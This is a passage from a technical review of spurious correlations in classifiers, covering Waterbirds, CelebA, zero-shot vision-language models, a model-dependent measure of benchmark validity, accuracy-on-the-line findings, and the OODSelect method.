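On Waterbirds, ERM's 32.2% is at least 31 points below the scores of the pretrained networks in the previous table. The drop for last-layer retraining was even larger. Yang and colleagues got 89.0% with that method without group labels, but they started from a pretrained network and may also have retrained on different data. The training set has fewer than 5,000 pictures, which seems too few to learn good features for birds, and last-layer retraining can't add features the network lacks. ERM's accuracy on data like the training set was only 88.8%, below the 95% available from the background alone, so these networks had not learned either the birds or the backgrounds well.

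CelebA has 34 times as many training pictures as Waterbirds, and pretraining seems to give ERM no advantage there. ERM trained from scratch on CelebA has slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the 40.3% to 44.6% of pretrained networks, though differences in model selection could explain this. But on Waterbirds, part of the success that papers attribute to a robust training method may come from pretraining on ImageNet. ImageNet includes dog breeds as well as birds, so the same concern applies to Spawrious, where the task is to classify dog breeds.

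### When the core feature predicts the label fully

The generative classifier in the last row does well on Waterbirds without pretraining or group labels. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture. A generative classifier learns how likely the picture is given each label, and then chooses

the label y with the highest p(x | y) · p(y)

where x is the picture. For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they add noise to it and check which label helps the model remove the noise most accurately.

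Their explanation is that a generative model has to describe the whole picture, so it can't rely on the background alone as an ordinary classifier can. Measurements on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, support this. The training signal from majority examples quickly vanished in an ordinary classifier, but in the generative classifier the signal from both majority and minority examples stayed strong.

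They also tested two other explanations. Training a model on its input does not seem to be enough to improve the features, because adding such an objective to an ordinary text classifier left its worst-group accuracy at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier. Size also seems unlikely to explain why the generative image model did better. It had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the ordinary model, but larger ordinary networks did not do better on Waterbirds, and the text models in the comparison had the same size and architecture.

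In a numerical example of when the approach should work, the label y is +1 or −1. The core feature equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its sign is almost never wrong, while the spurious feature has the correct sign 90% of the time. Another 1,024 features contain only noise. With as few as 16 training examples, a simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands of examples to stop relying on it.

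When Li and colleagues raised the noise in the core feature to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one, on average and on the minority groups. At that noise level, a classifier using only the core feature would still be right about 95% of the time, more often than one using only the spurious feature. The generative classifier's advantage therefore requires a core feature that is very consistent, not just more predictive than the spurious one.

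On the original Colored MNIST, a generative classifier that had learned the training distribution perfectly would give the same label probabilities as a perfect ordinary classifier, so it would also follow the colour. In Waterbirds, models rely on the background mostly because they fail to learn to recognise the bird. Better features, more data and different architectures can therefore help with Waterbirds without helping with Colored MNIST.

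Generative classifiers also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues describe the computation needed to classify images with diffusion models as impractically high. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher than ERM's, but its average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM.

### Do larger vision-language models do better?

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify pictures without training on the task. The user writes a description t_y for each label, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The model converts the picture and the descriptions into lists of numbers, and chooses

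the label y with the highest similarity between φ_image(x) and φ_text(t_y)

where φ_image and φ_text are the networks that do the conversion. This is called *zero-shot* classification. Any reliance on a spurious feature must then come from the pictures and captions in the model's original training data, where nobody controls the correlation.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models in this way on CelebA and UrbanCars. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets contain between 13 million and 12.8 billion examples. The task in UrbanCars is to tell city cars from country cars, and each picture has two spurious features, an urban or rural background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow.

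These combinations make eight groups. If each spurious feature contradicted the label in 5% of training pictures, independently of the other, both would contradict it in only 0.25%. This rarity makes UrbanCars difficult for methods that train on it, but does not affect a zero-shot test, which uses no UrbanCars training pictures.

On CelebA, the best model had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as group DRO, which needs a gender label for every training photograph. The same model was the best on UrbanCars among those the study lists individually, with 86.4%. But other models with similar ImageNet accuracy did far worse on UrbanCars, including one with 31.2%.

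The table shows how size was related to these scores. The first two rows are rank correlations, which are 1 if larger models or datasets always do better and 0 if there is no such tendency. The last row compares models that differ only in the size of the image network:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
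| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger image network | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

A larger network improved ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, but accuracy on UrbanCars rose in 12 and fell in 13. The average fall of 4.2 points is weak evidence that size does harm, because the 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models and many share a model. Comparing the smallest and largest model in each set gives six falls, four rises and one tie. Five of the six falls are in the related SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, where accuracy fell in every set. The results support the claim that choosing a larger model does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy.

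The effect of model size also depended on whether the background and the object matched the car. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when both matched and 0.16 when both conflicted. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was nearly the same in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context points to the right label.

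The choice of descriptions may account for part of the result. The researchers described city cars as compact, sports or sedan cars, and country cars as trucks, jeeps or pickups. A model could score poorly on a group because these descriptions don't match how it classifies cars, even if it ignores the background. When they repeated the test with 80 different sentence templates, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That correlation is still weak, but with 194 models it is unlikely to be due to chance.

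Sarridis and colleagues consider the quality of the training data more important. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully selected dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole 25-point gap to data selection. But DFNDR-2B also includes what its creators call dataset reinforcement, and the models trained on it seem to come mostly from one family, so other differences may contribute.

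The same study includes a closer comparison between models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, and models trained on CommonPool-1B, its unfiltered counterpart. The models trained on the filtered data had much higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (81.1% compared with 52.7%), but both sets of models averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars.

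## Whether spurious-correlation benchmarks agree with one another

Someone with a new dataset usually picks a training method from published scores on other datasets. This works only if methods that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) found that no method was best across all the shifts it tested, and that knowing the dataset alone was not enough to pick the best method in advance. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked whether benchmarks disagree because some of them are flawed.

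### How far the rankings differ

Bell and colleagues started from the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for SubpopBench. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0%, and the second worst on NICO++, with 23.7%. NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object, plant and animal in six contexts, such as grass, rock or dim light. For each pair of benchmarks, Bell and colleagues calculated Pearson's r, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Scores on the WILDS benchmarks were similarly inconsistent.

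A single method can change these correlations substantially. Across the 19 methods with published scores, r between Waterbirds and NICO++ is about −0.15, but it becomes +0.18 when last-layer retraining is excluded. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of outliers, is about +0.16 even with that method included. With so few methods, none of these three values is distinguishable from zero, so a method's rank on Waterbirds is almost no help in predicting its rank on NICO++, in either direction. Between Waterbirds and CelebA, r is about 0.38, and it rises to 0.70 when one method that scored 24.4% on CelebA is excluded.

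The best method can also change when researchers rerun the same benchmark. The published scores used oracle selection, while Bell and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. In their runs, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, did best on Waterbirds. Focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples, did best on NICO++, where it had been in the bottom third of the published ranking. The best method also changed on MetaShift, CivilComments and ImageNetBG, but not on CelebA or MultiNLI. Chance and model selection therefore probably explain some of the disagreement between benchmarks.

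NICO++ seems especially noisy because it has hundreds of groups, some of them small. Focal loss had a worst-group accuracy of 37.78% on it, averaged over three runs. Three runs on a group of 50 images can't give that average, but accuracies of 40%, 40% and 33.3% can. In a group of 15 images, 40% and 33.3% differ by one image.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that real disagreement between benchmarks can come from the kind of change each one tests. Methods that use group information are better suited to Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is simple and its link to the label changes a lot, than to much of DomainBed, where the changes are subtle and spread over many dimensions.

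### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must produce very different accuracies in different groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power.** Different training methods must get different worst-group accuracies. The measure is the standard deviation over the 22 methods they tested.
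- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree most with benchmarks of similar difficulty, and less with others. The idea comes from the social sciences, where two valid measures of the same thing should give similar results.

Bell and colleagues want the definition of "similar difficulty" in the third requirement to reflect how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation.

### Why mutual information is not enough

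The normalised measure that Yang and colleagues use is based on the mutual information between the label Y and the attribute A:

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) · log [ P(y, a) / (P(y) · P(a)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of label and attribute. The formula contains only the frequencies of these combinations, so it ignores what a model can see. A model that receives Colored MNIST in greyscale cannot use colour at all, yet the mutual information between colour and label is the same as before. Similarly, replacing every background in Waterbirds with noise would remove the problem without changing the mutual information. Replacing the birds with noise would make it worse, again without changing the number.

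Mutual information also can't show which of two equally predictive features a model will learn. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the training texts were code in Spanish and prose in English, so language and text type predicted the label equally well. A language model fine-tuned on these texts classified Spanish prose and English code by language, not text type.

### K, a measure that depends on the model

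Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models:

K = log [ P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM) ]

X_WG and Y_WG are the inputs and labels in the worst test group. M_ERM is a network trained with ERM. M_RW is the same network trained with each example's loss weighted by the inverse of its group's size, which discourages it from using the spurious feature.

A high K means that the reweighted model gives the right labels in the worst group much higher probability than the ordinary model does, so the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. If K is near zero, reweighting makes little difference, and if K is negative, reweighting makes those labels less probable. The reported values are so small that K is presumably an average per image. If K uses natural logarithms, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds would then correspond to typical probabilities of, for example, 75%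 for the reweighted model and 20% for the ordinary one.

Several checks support K. It rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, and rose when they added noise to the birds. They also built two datasets. Citybirds, which is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, has the same K as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants uses pictures from Asia and Europe whose region is hard to recognise, and its K is only 0.22. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave almost the same values of K (r = 0.97).

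### How the benchmarks score

The spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity is a slope, the amount by which r falls for each unit of difference in K. A benchmark whose K is one unit away from that of Waterbirds is expected to have a correlation with Waterbirds 0.41 lower than a benchmark with the same K as Waterbirds.

| Benchmark | K | Spread over groups (ERM) | Spread over methods | Convergent validity |
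|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
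| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. They set no numerical cut-offs, and some verdicts are close. MetaShift counts as valid with a spread of 2.95 points across methods, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16.

Colored MNIST has the largest spread over groups and nearly the largest over methods, so it separates methods sharply, but mostly those that deal with the colour from those that don't. LISA scored 71.09%, resampling (which draws rare kinds of example more often) 70.99%, and group DRO 70.83%. These scores are close to the 75% ceiling of the original recipe and too close together to rank the three methods. Colored MNIST also has lower convergent validity than Waterbirds, so a similar K is a weaker sign that another benchmark will rank methods the same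 way.

Colored MNIST has a lower K than Waterbirds, even though ERM does far worse on it. The flipped labels are a likely reason, because even a model that reads every digit correctly can't give the recorded labels a high probability. In the two-bit model with the original proportions, K is 0.96, close to the measured 0.80. A low K can therefore result from noisy labels even when the spurious feature is harmful.

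### Doubts about K and the third requirement

ImageNetBG's result follows partly from how SubpopBench sets it up. That version has no background labels, so the nine classes serve as groups. Because the classes are equally common, reweighting gives every example the same weight. The reweighted model is therefore an ordinary one, and K has to be about zero. The result is a good reason not to compare group-based methods on this version, but it doesn't show that backgrounds are harmless in ImageNet.

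CheXpert has a slightly higher K than Waterbirds, but the normalised mutual information between its label and the patients' race and gender is below 0.001, compared with 0.67 for Waterbirds. About 90% of CheXpert's X-rays have the same label. Weighting by group size also gives more weight to the rare label, so K probably measures label imbalance here more than a spurious correlation. The best method on CheXpert gives rare labels more weight, which fits this explanation.

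The convergent validity scores also rest on little data, since each slope comes from a line through about nine points. One of the points for Waterbirds is Citybirds, which has the same birds, group sizes and K. The two should agree closely, which steepens both slopes, and they have the two highest scores in the table.

MultiNLI's failure is also doubtful because its slope must depend on comparisons that Bell and colleagues consider invalid. They note that K is not comparable between image and language networks, and CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the table.

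If all benchmarks ranked methods identically, every slope would be zero and every benchmark would fail the requirement. The slope is informative only if benchmarks disagree mainly because of differences in K.

### Does the benchmark with the nearest K give good advice?

Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared the chosen method with resampling, which had the best average over the valid benchmarks, and with group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks.

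| New dataset | Nearest benchmark | Worst-group accuracy with its best method | With resampling | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.41% | 85.37% | 87.22% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 73.95% | 74.21% | 71.82% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 88.52% | 88.16% | 89.46% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 71.09% | 70.99% | 70.83% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 72.31% | 80.00% | 75.90% |
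| NICO++ | MetaShift | 35.56% | 35.56% | 33.33% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 86.68% | 85.57% | 84.79% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 59.25% | 58.81% | 58.65% |

Choosing a method by its performance on the nearest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting an exact tie on NICO++. Most of the gains are small. On CelebA the advantage over group DRO is 0.19 points, while the standard error for the worst group, which has about 180 images, is about 2.5 points. This approach beat group DRO on six datasets and lost on two. If the two were equally likely to win on each dataset, a record at least this good would occur 14% of the time.

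The largest difference in the table is on MetaShift, where following the nearest K led to LISA, which scored 7.7 points below resampling. Because of this loss, following the nearest K was on average 0.5 points worse than always using resampling, though it was 0.35 points better than always using group DRO. With so few benchmarks, the nearest one may not be similar. MetaShift's nearest neighbour was Colored MNIST, whose K is 0.62 higher, and NICO++, whose K is lower, was only slightly farther away. CelebA's K differs from its nearest neighbour's by more than one unit.

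Dollar Street is the closest of the eight to a practical case. The task is to recognise 42 kinds of household object in photographs from around the world, grouped by geographic region. Earlier work had found that image models do worse outside Western countries. Following the advice gained 0.6 points over group DRO, but the low K may be the more useful result, because it suggests that spurious correlations are not the main cause of the regional differences in accuracy. Methods designed to remove them may therefore be the wrong remedy, a possibility that Bell and colleagues raise.

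K also requires group labels for both training and test images, so someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't use the advice. Randomly changing some of these labels made K less reliable.

### Learning which method to use

Jiang and Teney (2024) worked on the same problem at the same time in *OOD-Chameleon*, but built many small datasets instead of relying on a few benchmarks. They drew 720 training sets from CelebA, each with 200 to 1,000 photographs, varying the strength of the spurious correlation and the imbalance of the labels and attributes. They trained models on each set with five methods, including ERM and group DRO. A small neural network learned to predict from a dataset's properties which methods would come within five percentage points of the best one. The properties include label imbalance as a separate number, which avoids the confusion that affects K on CheXpert.

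On unseen CelebA tasks, the selector picked a suitable method 75.0% of the time, compared with 38.6% for a rule that copied the choice from the most similar past datasets. This casts some doubt on advice based on nearest neighbours, but it does not test K directly, because the rule used several properties and different data. The practical gain was smaller, with a worst-group error of 47.7% for the selector, 49.3% for the nearest-neighbour rule, and 49.8% for the best single method.

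The selector also worked on 180 tasks made from coloured digits, although it was trained only on data from CelebA. It picked a suitable method 82.7% of the time, and its worst-group error was 23.5%, compared with 25.1% for the method that had been best on CelebA overall. With a stronger pretrained network, the errors were 15.6% for the selector and 16.0% for that method. Errors this low show that these tasks lack the flipped labels of the original coloured-digit benchmark and are therefore easier.

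Jiang and Teney also tried replacing group labels with clusters of the images within each class. The selector's success rate fell from 75.0% to 73.2% on CelebA and rose from 80.6% to 83.4% on MetaShift. With the stronger network, it fell by four to seven points. Clustering makes the approach more widely usable than K, but so far only for tasks with two labels and two attribute values.

### Later tests of benchmark validity

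Nobody seems to have repeated the K analysis on a new set of image benchmarks, but researchers have since tested language-model benchmarks for convergent validity. *BenchBrowser* (2026) measures it by how similarly two benchmarks for the same skill rank models. Rank correlation would also suit spurious-correlation benchmarks, because a single outlying method can reverse the sign of Pearson's r.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results. They tested *discriminant validity*, which requires benchmarks for different concepts to agree less than benchmarks for the same concept. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning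 benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

The same problem could affect the image benchmarks. Waterbirds and Citybirds may agree because both paste the same birds onto scenes, not because their K is equal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need differently built benchmarks with the same K and similarly built benchmarks with different K. Bell and colleagues made some of the second kind by varying the correlation in Waterbirds, but they used them to check K rather than to compare rankings of methods.

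*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* proposes another condition, that the spurious correlation must change between training and test data in a way that harms a model relying on it.

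## Whether real distribution shifts behave like a reversed colour

On Colored MNIST, a classifier that improves its training accuracy by using colour loses accuracy in the reversed test environment. With real changes of setting, researchers mostly find that models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that, for many pairs of datasets, accuracy on familiar data almost exactly predicts accuracy on new data.

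### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out data from the same source (in-distribution) and on data from another source (out-of-distribution). They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and they differed in settings, training time and amount of training data.

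Both axes use the *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the points often lie close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
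| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, camera traps, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

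FMoW and iWildCam belong to WILDS. FMoW's out-of-distribution score is the accuracy in the worst environment, where the environments are regions of the world, so its result shows that the pattern can still hold for worst-environment accuracy.

The lines usually lie below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy on the new data but mostly keep their order. Miller and colleagues showed how this can happen in a numerical model with two normally distributed classes. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ. For any linear classifier,

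Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%. The shift also moves the data in a random direction, but in many dimensions a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any particular classifier's weights, so this movement hardly affects accuracy. The researchers point out that the line can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. Colored MNIST is closer to that case, because its designers reversed the feature that classifiers learn to rely on in ordinary training.

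For a classifier that uses only colour, the reversal in Colored MNIST causes the largest loss of accuracy possible for a shift of its size. An older theoretical result shows that a classifier's accuracy on two distributions can't differ by more than the total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the two-bit model, the distance between the pooled training data and the test data is 0.75, and the colour-only classifier's accuracy falls by that full amount, from 85% to 10%.

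The second argument against the analogy is that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no specialised method was clearly better than ERM on the realistic datasets in DomainBed. If both findings hold in general, someone who wants a model to work in new settings should train the most accurate ordinary model they can and not worry much about spurious features.

### What the shape of the plot means

A rising line is only one of the patterns that researchers have found. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, relate the main patterns to the severity of the shift:

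| Pattern | Usual interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and the same features help on both datasets | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 |
| Vertical line | Several solutions fit the training data equally well, but they differ on new data | Sketches to photographs in PACS |
| Flat line at low accuracy | The shift is so severe that no model does well on the new data | Infographics to quick drawings in DomainNet |
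| Falling line | A feature that helps on familiar data does harm on new data | Camelyon17, tissue images from several hospitals |

In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST, accuracy in the reversed environment falls linearly as in-distribution accuracy rises. Suppose a model classifies some share of the images by colour and the rest by digit. As the share classified by colour grows from 0 to 100%, in-distribution accuracy rises from 75% to 85% and accuracy in the reversed environment falls from 75% to 10%, a loss of 6.5 points for each point gained.

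The slope depends on the models plotted as well as on the data. Networks that ignore colour but differ in how well they read digits would each have the same accuracy in both environments, somewhere between 50% and 75%, so they would lie on a rising line.

### When a shift exposes reliance on a spurious feature

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers another explanation for the rising lines. It argues that many benchmarks are *misspecified*, meaning that they never change the spurious correlation in a way that harms a model relying on it. A high score on such a benchmark says little about robustness, because a model that uses every correlation in its training data can also do well. The paper also derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when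 those conditions hold.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same research, states one such condition in words. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse in the new data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

Colored MNIST shows what "sufficiently" means. The table keeps the training data fixed, with colour matching 85% of the labels, and varies the test environment:

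| Colour matches the label in the test | Colour-only model | Digit-only model | Change in test accuracy per extra point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 75% | +1.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | +0.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | −2.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | −6.5 |

Using colour still improves accuracy when colour becomes slightly less reliable. It lowers accuracy only when colour predicts the label less accurately than the digit does. A benchmark therefore does not need to reverse the correlation completely, but if the correlation only drops from 85% to 80%, the models that rely on colour would score higher, even though the benchmark is meant to detect them.

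Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an audit of leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, which found that most still show accuracy on the line. The researchers also applied their framework to CivilComments. They list a few well-specified datasets and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that suddenly change how features relate to labels. They recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and warn against averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide the few that test what people care about.

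The terminology differs between papers and can confuse readers. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for a training objective that conflicts with accuracy on new data. This conflict produces a falling line, but in the audit, a benchmark with a falling line counts as well specified.

The slope is also an imperfect test of a benchmark. A line can disappear without any spurious feature. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images themselves. A line can also slope upward even when the spurious correlation reverses. If Colored MNIST had no flipped labels, a model that read the digit would score 100% in both training and the test, while a model that followed the colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. Models that relied less on colour would then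 do better in both. Such a benchmark would still expose reliance on colour, because the colour-only model would do badly in the test.

The audit shows that popular benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model relies on spurious features, but not how often harmful shifts occur in practice. Keeping only the datasets where the correlation reverses or collapses gives researchers better stress tests, but the collection no longer represents the changes that models typically encounter.

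### Falling lines on real datasets

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises because of the models they compared. Their main example is Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images. The test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Miller and colleagues had found no clear trend on this dataset. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

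Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They kept each network's features and retrained the last layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within almost every network, longer training raised accuracy on familiar hospitals slightly and lowered it at the new one. When they plotted all ten networks together but included only the models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical line and the downward trend disappeared.

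They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed the layers to respond to different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern easier to see. In several plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell as in-distribution accuracy increased.

Four of five further datasets showed falling patterns. In one, models sort summaries of scientific preprints into 172 categories, and the test papers come from a different period. Another is Waterbirds, where the plots compare worst-group accuracy with in-distribution accuracy for both fine-tuned networks and linear classifiers on fixed features. Some of those models used resampling or other balancing methods, which by design give up some accuracy on common groups, so part of the trade-off reflects the choice of methods.

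On Waterbirds, a falling line appears more easily with some test scores than with others. Suppose a change to a model gains one point on birds with their usual background and loses k points on the others. Its accuracy on data like the training set rises as long as k is below 19, because usual backgrounds make up 95% of that data. Its average on the balanced test set falls only if k exceeds 1, but its accuracy on the unusual backgrounds falls for any k above 0. When k is between 0 and 1, the worst-group score can therefore fall even though the balanced average rises.

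Model selection limits what the Spawrious results can show. Lynch and colleagues, who created the benchmark, reported no correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, with every method scoring 98% to 99% in-distribution. Teney and colleagues reply that every method had been tuned for in-distribution accuracy, which left only a narrow range of that accuracy to examine. That range could not have revealed a trade-off. The same objection applies to any study that selects models on training environments and then reports that accuracy on those environments is a good guide to out-of-distribution accuracy.

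This is good evidence that falling lines occur outside artificial datasets, but weaker evidence that they matter in ordinary use. On Camelyon17, ordinary models had a narrow range of in-distribution accuracies, and the clearest patterns came from a method designed to find unusual solutions. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often this happens.

### The effect of wrong labels

The designers of Colored MNIST flipped 25% of its labels, whereas the realistic benchmarks are not designed to have label noise. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied how such noise changes the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They built their own version of Colored MNIST, with varying amounts of label noise in training and none in the test labels, and trained networks of different widths until they fitted every training label.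 The two accuracies rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, one fell as the other rose.

They found the same thing on satellite images. They selected images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of regions and labels, then replaced labels at a rate of 50% and trained about 400 models. The correlation was negative among models that fitted all the training labels. It was positive without label noise, and more weakly positive among models that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. With noise but no link between region and label, there was almost no correlation. The negative correlation therefore seems to require both label noise and a link between region and label in these datasets.

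In their explanation, the core feature can't help a network fit a wrong label, so the network has to use irrelevant details instead. Each detail gets only a small weight, but the effects add up if the shift moves many details against the right answer. Suppose 100 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each by 0.25 in that direction. The classifier's score then falls by 2.5, which is enough to overturn a correct prediction with a score of 2. More training data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger training set has more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with 300 features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

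In those simulations, Sanyal and colleagues used each trained classifier's weights to shift the data in the worst direction for that classifier. As they turned the shift away from this direction, the correlation became positive again, which agrees with Miller and colleagues' theory of random shifts.

The line falls on the original Colored MNIST probably mainly because flipping labels makes the digit a worse predictor than colour, so gains in training accuracy come from colour. Memorisation probably matters less, because the ERM network in the first experiments had a training accuracy of 87.4% and so had memorised few of the flipped labels. If only 10% of labels were flipped, the line between using only the digit and using only colour would rise instead. How closely a dataset resembles Colored MNIST therefore depends on how well its core feature predicts the recorded label, as well as on what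 happens to the spurious feature.

### OODSelect: searching for the failures inside an average

A rising line for a whole dataset can coexist with a falling line for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built OODSelect to find such parts. The method works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and record each model's in-distribution accuracy.
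2. Record which examples from the new setting each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, then search for the S examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The search in step 3 gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and minimises

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − Σ_j s_j)²

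The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The method needs no group labels and no guess about the spurious feature. The researchers call the relationship inverse when the correlation is below −0.3. The table lists the largest inverse subset they report for each dataset:

| Dataset | New setting | Examples in new setting | Largest inverse subset | Share | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
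| Chest X-rays, finding or none | Another hospital dataset | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Other identity groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS, everyday objects | Another photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita, wild animals | Another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
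| PACS, objects in four styles | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

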